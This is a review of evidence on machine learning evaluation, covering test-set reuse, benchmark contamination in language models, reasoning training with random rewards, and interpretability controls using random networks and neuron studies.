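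Engstrom and colleagues showed each image in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurement had put the new images slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, they estimated an accuracy drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points instead of 11.7. The slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09. The corrected data therefore suggest that later models' gains carry over in full to the new images, but no longer that these models do especially well on them. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, other differences between the two sets, or selection bias that the correction missed.

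### Competitions with a second test set

Researchers can use competitions on the website Kaggle to test whether reuse spoils rankings without rebuilding a dataset. Throughout a competition, contestants see a public ranking based on one test set, and a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two rankings across more than a hundred competitions and, somewhat to their surprise, found "little evidence of substantial overfitting".

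In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed this work along with studies of handwritten digits, reading comprehension and film ratings, and found little or no overfitting on any of these benchmarks after as much as a decade of reuse. They caution that most of the studies concern classification, and that overfitting may be worse on tasks where a model predicts a quantity. Rankings can survive even large changes in the data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. The main network designs of the ImageNet era, when trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

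The suspicion that reusing test sets spoils rankings can also be an untested belief. The theory correctly describes what someone deliberately trying to cheat could achieve, but researchers assumed it also described ordinary practice before anyone had measured the damage on a large scale. Anyone who dismissed the ImageNet ranking because of this theory would have discarded good information about which models were better.

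Researchers have several explanations for the mild effect. People may respond mainly to clear improvements over the best previous score, so most evaluations would not affect what they try next. The models they try also resemble one another, and the networks in the CIFAR-10 study made many of the same errors, so there may be few chances to pick a model that suits the test set by luck. Recht and colleagues could not tell which of these two explanations mattered more. Feldman and colleagues add that the worst case becomes milder as the number of classes grows.

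The first explanation may not extend to language models, because their leaderboards often report many tasks and a model can be best in many ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that for a fixed number of tasks, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. If the number of tasks grows like log k, the test set must grow like √k. They also simulated an attacker on four language-model benchmarks who saw task scores only for submissions that no earlier submission had beaten on every task. The attacker finished first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when the only feedback was a new record in the overall score. The attacks took thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

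### Contamination

Contamination means test questions, or close copies, appear in the training data. It differs from test-set reuse, in which developers learn only scores. A contaminated model has had the chance to memorize the questions and often the answers.

Language models are especially likely to have seen test questions in training because they learn from collections of web pages too large for anyone to read through. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways the questions get in: the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions, fine-tuning datasets with similar questions, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large web collection and flagged 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, as contaminated.

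Finding a test question in a model's training data doesn't show how much it raised the model's score. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a French and English language model whose developers deliberately trained one version on test questions. Its scores rose less than they expected, and they think the rest of the training text limited the memorization. Measuring the effect in other people's models requires new questions, just as it required new images for image benchmarks.

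Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write 1,205 new problems like those in GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic word problems. The writers had no help from a language model, and the new set, called GSM1k, was matched to GSM8K on the number of steps and the size of the answers. To compare difficulty directly, the researchers also tested people, who solved on average 4.4 of the new problems and 4.1 of the old ones in 15 minutes. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

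The worst models lost about 8 points on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Overfitted models could still reason to some extent. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy on fresh questions, which suggests memorization. There were clear exceptions, including one of the most overfitted models, which assigned the text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such gaps can also arise when developers train on similar problems or use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. Choosing versions this way is test-set reuse, so a drop on fresh questions doesn't by itself establish contamination.

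### Language-model rankings in 2026

GSM1k tested models that are now more than two years old. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) examined rankings, using the answers of 47 public models to four benchmarks. The models' order on the original questions and their order on paraphrased questions had a rank correlation of 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and no model moved more than three places. With newly written questions, the correlation was 0.972.

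This null result is informative because paraphrasing did reveal contamination in the control models. On GSM8K, two models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions fell 10 and 17 places when the questions were paraphrased. Contamination seems to have raised public models' scores by similar amounts, leaving their order unchanged. But these models are from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, and the top few could still change places even when the correlation is high across models of very different ability.

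Some newer models are contaminated much more than their rivals. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have had only pretraining. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other test questions and their answers, which were not in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in the original, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Counting every reproduced question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first place to last.

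That adjustment is severe because it assumes that ERNIE could not have solved any of the leaked questions without the leak. If it could have earned about 70% of the lost credit anyway, it would have matched the best of the other three models, whose unadjusted averages were 78 to 80%. The leak makes ERNIE's first place meaningless, and finding its actual rank would require testing it on new questions.

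The same researchers tested two finished models on 89 programming tasks and on slightly altered versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%, so their order stayed the same. As with ImageNet, the scores may have dropped partly because the altered tasks were harder. There was a more specific sign of contamination on another benchmark, where Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. An automatic judge found this on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the model's predecessor. However, a capable model might guess some of these requirements. In a related test, the model listed the permitted ranges of the four voices in a Bach-style chorale, which it could have learned from music textbooks.

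Even with clean data, the top of a leaderboard is uncertain. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that the leading scores on 14 benchmarks are between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high, because sorting noisy scores favours lucky models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, they could not distinguish 13 of the 173 models from the leader. Hardt notes that on some popular benchmarks that average over many tasks, adding weak models can change the order at the top. To address unequal exposure to the test material, he proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that all are similarly prepared.

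## Reasoning training with random rewards

Contamination can mislead researchers about training methods as well as models. Developers now train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards the right ones. When a model's accuracy on mathematics problems rises during this training, it seems obvious that the model improved because the rewards indicated which answers were right.

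In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning training with random and deliberately wrong rewards in place of correct ones. In a blog post about the work, they called it conventional wisdom that this training needs high-quality supervision, and wrote "Our findings shocked us." They wrote this after seeing the results, so hindsight may have influenced what they said. They also acknowledged that other groups had already reported large gains with one labelled problem or none.

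### How the training works

The usual algorithm is called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The program gives the model a problem and samples a group of answers, 16 in these experiments. A checker compares each final answer with the answer key and awards a reward r of 1 or 0. The program then computes an advantage for each answer:

A = (r − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

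If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The program adjusts the weights to make every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage and less likely in answers with a negative one. Then it samples new answers and repeats these steps.

Now suppose a coin flip replaces the checker. An answer's advantage then averages zero, whether or not the answer is right. Starting with a good model doesn't change this. Most of the answers rewarded would be right, but as Shao and colleagues point out, so would most of the answers penalized.

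### Results for each kind of reward

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Reward | Which answers earn it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
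| Wrong | Those that match a wrong answer the untrained model often gave | 24.1 points |
| Random | Any answer, with probability 50% | 21.4 points |
| Format | Those that put something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 points |

On the harder AIME 2024 competition, wrong and random rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards.

Other models responded differently. Two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI improved with correct rewards but not much with random, wrong or format rewards. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed level or got worse with these flawed rewards. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, a close relative of the mathematics model, did not clearly improve with random rewards, though it did with all the others.

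The result for wrong rewards needs some caution because an answer that doesn't match the key may still be right, a problem that random rewards don't have. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used supposedly wrong labels but rechecked them, and 16.4% turned out to be correct, according to Gupta and Joshi's *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. When the labels really were all wrong, the trained model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct labels.

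### A low starting score

Part of the gain came from a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to the wording around a problem. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of lorem ipsum before each problem, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, close to the 70.8% it reached after training with random rewards.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticized this and other papers for measuring gains from understated starting scores. They argued that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained one is given a few worked examples, which are easy to add. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced much of the problem to the chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's message from the reply. The untrained model had never seen this markup and did better without it. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from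 adapting to the markup.

A better prompt therefore achieves most of the gain from random rewards on this benchmark. Correct rewards still did better, raising accuracy to 78.5%. The prompt result also doesn't explain how a model could learn anything, even a format, from random rewards.

### Habits the model already had

Before the reasoning training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It could not run the code, so it wrote the output itself, often accurately. Shao and colleagues called this code reasoning. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%, and accuracy rose along with it.

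That is only a correlation, so the researchers also manipulated the habit directly. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without training, but the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. A reward for including the word "python" also helped the Qwen mathematics models and did little for the others. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the researchers combined it with a ban on code. But wrong rewards still produced their full gain on MATH-500 under the same ban, so code can't be the whole explanation. Rewarding answers that avoided repetition also helped.

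The useful habit also differed between models. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate without it, and nearly all of its improvement came on problems where it switched from code to ordinary language. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with format or wrong rewards alone, but when the ban on code was added, it gained 8.9 points with format rewards and 5.5 with wrong rewards.

These experiments explain what changed in the models. They don't explain why a coin flip should favour a useful habit over a useless one.

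### The clipping rule

Shao and colleagues suggested that the algorithm itself supplies the direction. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers, and a clipping rule limits how far they can move the model. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. The algorithm tries to increase

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where "clip" replaces any value outside the stated range with the nearest limit, and ε was 0.2. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, further rewards have no effect, but penalties still lower it. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes otherwise cancel, so this leaves a net push downwards.

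A token with probability 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024. For a token with probability 0.85, the limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the one-sided penalty never applies to it. The argument is that probability therefore drifts towards what the model already tends to write. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this is code that often leads to the right answer.

To test this, the researchers removed clipping in three ways. On average, random rewards then produced no gain and no increase in code. But individual runs without clipping varied widely between seeds, and some reached high accuracy. Two of the three ways also cut the number of weight updates by a factor of eight, so they didn't isolate the effect of clipping.

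Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Exploration vs Exploitation* with the same main settings and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it seems, because with random rewards only the correction has a consistent direction. The improvement in runs without any clipping is stronger evidence against it.

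Clipping consistently made outputs less varied. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same effect with random rewards in many model families. Most of those families gained little accuracy, so clipping can at best explain why a model's existing tendencies become stronger, but not why this sometimes improves accuracy.

### Memorized test questions

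Wu and colleagues proposed that the useful habit was recalling test problems from memory. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of them. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen could not reproduce the rest of any problem from a benchmark released after the model.

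Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps, which no model could have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced small, unstable gains that faded on the longer expressions, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. They concluded that contamination was the main cause of the original gains.

The AIME 2025 results fit this explanation. The questions are newer than the models that Shao and colleagues tested, and flawed rewards changed accuracy on them by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while correct rewards kept a clear advantage. The test has only 30 questions, so differences below about 2 points mean little. But AIME 2025 is also harder than MATH-500, and long sums with many decimal places require different skills from competition problems, so either test might also remove the benefit of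 a habit of writing code.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looked for memorization inside the models and identified layers that seem to trigger recall of memorized answers. For these tests, it counted a question as leaked if a model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model could also make that change because it had learned the format or started writing code, so the selection partly assumes what the study set out to show.

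### Gains without memorized questions

Chen and colleagues argued that a model's strength matters more than contamination. They used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model's answers, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. This run had no clipping and later broke down, but a run with clipping improved by a similar amount. A smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may also have been contaminated, did not show comparable gains.

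So the effect isn't unique to Qwen. However, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and the model it learned from show contamination on MATH-500, so this is a poor test of the memorization account. Their theory also doesn't explain why any model gains from random rewards, although it can help explain why some lose less. If n of G sampled answers are right, replacing correct rewards with random ones removes an expected n(G − n)/G units of push towards the right answers. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 units when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are right. The expected push that remains is zero in every case.

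Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran a better-controlled comparison using synthetic problems. They compared two saved versions of one OLMo2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, when training had moved to more carefully selected, task-focused text. They saved a set of answers from each version, attached random rewards, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of version and answer set.

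| Source of the answers | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from identical training data, so the difference must come from the model. Since the problems were synthetic, leaked test questions can't fully explain the gains. But the averages depend heavily on chance. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards can evidently push a model into a much better way of answering, but they rarely did in that setting.

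In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction prompts the model to behave as it would when doing mathematics, and random updates can then strengthen that behaviour.

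The evidence therefore best supports the broad explanation that training brings out abilities the model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, these probably include recalling memorized questions and answers, reasoning in code, and using the expected format. Clipping may influence the process, but the runs without it suggest it isn't necessary. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed. Gupta and Joshi still consider the mechanism an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

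The original belief is partly right. Correct rewards beat random ones on every model family tested, and their advantage was clearest on new problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, correct rewards first increased the use of code, then reduced it as the model got better at reasoning in words. Random rewards did not produce this pattern. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) also argue that correct rewards favour sound reasoning over lucky guesses. The mistake was to treat a higher score as proof that the model had learned from the reward. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues themselves say that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

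### The missing control

Researchers who propose a new reward should already have been running a random-reward control. This control keeps the model, problems and algorithm the same and removes only the information in the reward. One such run took Shao and colleagues about a day on eight processors.

In the first table, majority voting seems almost as good as an answer key, with gains of 27.1 and 29.1 points over the untrained model. Compared with the random-reward control, the gains are 5.7 and 7.7 points. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, and Gupta and Joshi suggest reporting both random and format rewards. A similar control in interpretability replaces a trained network with a random one.

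A random control can also show that a method of choosing training problems doesn't help. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes a problem-selection filter that appeared to improve a small Qwen3 model's score by 0.010 over six seeds (p = 0.033). The researchers then fixed their analysis in advance and ran 18 new seeds, adding a control that selected problems at random. The filter's advantage over ordinary training vanished (−0.0004), so the new seeds alone would have exposed the false gain. The control also showed that the filter was no better than random selection, since the difference between them was too small to matter.

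### Results from one model family

Someone who saw random-reward results only for Qwen might conclude that reinforcement learning hardly needs correct answers, and would then get poor results from a Llama or OLMo model. Shao and colleagues also retested two published methods, one that trains on majority votes and one that trains on a single labelled problem. Both worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others.

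Tolerance of partly wrong rewards varies in the same way. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all were correct. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that tolerance also depends on the subject. Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science, but its performance on graph problems declined when 50% were wrong.

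The field has little protection against this error, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. Replicating a result in a second model family tests whether it holds beyond the first, which no control within one family can do. It would also have prevented the opposite overstatement, that only contaminated Qwen models respond to random rewards. Results from the synthetic problems and OLMo2 have since contradicted that claim.

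## Interpretability methods tested against random networks and simple baselines

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network computes its answers. They rarely know the true explanation in advance, so they need controls even more than people who study training methods do. If a technique gives equally convincing explanations for a trained network and one with random weights, which has learned nothing, its explanations are poor evidence of what the trained network has learned.

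Two linked beliefs have shaped much of this research. The first is that single neurons mix unrelated concepts and are therefore the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) treated this as settled when it wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The second is that a tool called a sparse autoencoder can separate the mixture and recover the concepts a network actually uses.

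### Explanations of image classifiers

Adebayo and colleagues had used random networks to test an earlier kind of explanation, the saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. A method that produces the same map whatever the network's weights are cannot be describing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates this with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Increasing x₁ changes the output by w₁ times the increase, so the pair (w₁, w₂) explains how sensitive the function is to each input, and different weights give a different explanation.

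*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested whether maps of the pixels that most affect a network's output depend on what the network has learned. One test compared the maps before and after randomizing a trained network's weights, either layer by layer until nothing learned remained, or one layer at a time with the others left alone. A second test compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods gave maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. One was guided backpropagation, which traces the gradient back to the pixels and discards negative values on the way.

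*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) corrected this result by showing that the outcome depends on the images. In its experiments, each picture contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and one network learned to name the shape while another learned to name the digit. A good map should highlight only the object that determines the label. Guided backpropagation's maps did so, and they looked clearly different from those it produced for a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a map that merely traces edges will outline the right object with almost any weights. The 2018 test did show that a plausible map proves little, but rejecting guided backpropagation on that basis was premature.

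### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Part of each layer is a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose internal units are called neurons. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

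The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a pattern across several neurons and only a few concepts are active at once. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a concept, the next layer multiplies the activations by that concept's direction, adds up the products and ignores a negative result. When only the first concept is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer correctly detects only that concept. When the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both appear at half strength. When all three are active, the activations cancel out and none can be detected. The arrangement therefore works only for concepts that rarely occur together, and it makes the first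 neuron respond to all three.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. It takes a list of activations x from the model under study and computes a longer list z, whose entries researchers call latents. From z it then builds a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Ax + a), x̂ = Bz + b,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and training sets A, B, a and b to minimize

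‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each column of B is the direction for one latent, and researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a concept.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the second concept is active, so x = (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with latents along the three concept directions needs one latent at strength 1. One with latents along the neurons' own axes needs two, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, which makes the penalty 37% higher. The penalty therefore favours the concept directions, but it also distorts the reconstruction somewhat. With one latent of strength z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2, so for λ = 0.1 the latent's strength is 0.95 instead of 1. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents.

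This loss doesn't depend on what the model does with its activations. Training rewards any short description of them, even one that the model never uses or that leaves out something the model needs. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with the reconstruction from a leading autoencoder of the time usually made a language model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Much of this damage was hard to see in published scores because they were calculated relative to the damage from setting the activations to zero, a baseline that almost any reconstruction beats.

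### Autoencoders trained on random networks

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short explanation. To score the explanation, researchers mark some tokens in other passages and have a language model use the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

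*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differed in their weights and in their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input.

| Version | Weights inside the network | Token embeddings |
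|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomized except for embeddings | Random | Trained |
| Fully randomized | Random | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Untrained | Starting values | Starting values |
| Control | Trained | New random numbers at every occurrence |

The two randomized versions kept the mean and variance of the trained weights. For each version, the researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers, with 64 latents per residual stream dimension and 32 latents active at a time. They then scored the labels of 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder.

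In the largest model, the scores of the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The usual measures of reconstruction quality were also broadly similar. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, which agrees with a 2023 test at Anthropic where label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so the good result on a tiny model was falsely reassuring about larger ones.

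A random network can score well because its latents tend to respond to one token or a handful, and a label such as "active on the word 'river'" is both easy to write and correct. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero for a latent that responds to a single token and three bits for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained network, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as expected if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way, so entropy showed an effect of training that the standard score missed.

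Some of the structure comes from language itself. Suppose the activations at one layer are x = Dz + noise, where each entry of z represents a concept and only a few are active. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W · noise, which is again a combination of a few active concepts, so a random layer passes sparse structure along. In simulations, random layers with a nonlinear step also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether passing sparsity along or increasing it matters more.

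They tested one model family on one collection of text. An earlier study they cite found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. Their result means that a high average label score can't show that the latents represent something learned, though many readers thought it did.

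### Known and unknown concepts

The latents might still be useful, whatever they represent. Several groups tested this in 2025 by comparing autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks. The usual simple method for detecting a known concept is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. A linear probe on the raw activations detected it almost perfectly. Probes limited to a few autoencoder latents did worse. The team published the results in March 2025 and then reduced its work on autoencoders.

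Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose conditions in which an autoencoder's ready-made list of concepts should help: few labelled examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. On 113 datasets, they compared a toolkit of standard probes with one that also included autoencoder probes. Autoencoder probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to the toolkit brought no consistent improvement. Comparing toolkits is better than counting the datasets on which each method did best, because a method that is no better than its rivals will still come out ahead on some by luck.

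The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) used two of Google's Gemma models and added a second task, steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any method that altered the activations. For detection, one of the best methods was to average the activations over texts with the concept and subtract the average over texts without it. Autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

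Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. People who write a prompt or train a probe must already know what to look for, but an autoencoder needs no labels and may find a concept that nobody thought of. None of the three tests measured this ability.

That is a fair limit on the negative results, but it makes the random-network control more important. Researchers can use labelled examples to check a detector for a known concept, but for a newly discovered one they may have little besides the label and its score, and random networks can produce good scores too. A discovery would be more convincing if researchers could also find the concept without the autoencoder, for example by collecting new examples of it and training a probe.

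### A second look at single neurons

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that neurons were readable all along, which would remove much of the reason for building autoencoders. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped make the case for superposition by co-authoring the 2020 article that introduced its best-known circuit.

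Earlier evidence that most individual neurons are hard to interpret had looked strong. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Cammarata now blames weak tools and, in InceptionV1, a design that trained the deep layers badly. Changes that help deep layers learn, with the same network size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

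If superposition is right, a network that runs short of neurons should start to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones merged related concepts instead, with one neuron for cars where a large network had many for different kinds of car. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes a more extreme test in which Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were still readable, though each covered more. One neuron for curves and rings, for example, replaced ten detectors of curves at different angles. According to the article, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, including fox faces and jets of water, and that round shapes reduce its activation.

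The essay's evidence for language models is an estimate from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Neurons in current models can have positive or negative activations, so Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many of the weak activations are examined and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only the earlier text.

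The essay's account of how neurons acquire several meanings makes the judgement even harder. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Watching a neuron develop this way during training is real evidence that its meanings are linked. Without that evidence, a determined reader can find a link between almost any two things, and "one job with offshoots" could describe nearly any neuron. To measure how lenient the judges are, researchers could mix the activating texts of two unrelated neurons and count how often the judges still find a single job.

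### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used a different measure. An MLP neuron affects the rest of the model by adding a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so they looked at what each neuron contributes as well as what activates it. They read the contributions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way of reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

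In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active in a prompt about password cracking and in another about the author of a Gospel. In both, it makes the word "John" more likely, first for the program John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a textbook case of polysemanticity, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

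Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This fits Cammarata's conclusion but is a narrower claim, because it concerns single occasions, while a neuron's job covers everything it does across all texts. Someone who sorts concepts by meaning might also count a hacking tool and an evangelist as two jobs, even if the same word names both.

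They tested another reason for giving up on neurons, that models spread each fact over many of them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it.

### Replies to the neuron findings

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these MLPs to zero on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A few strong activations seem to account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's output, and those are the easiest for people to describe. The researchers also report that most neurons have either a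 single function or one that matters far more than the rest, though some are "genuinely polysemantic".

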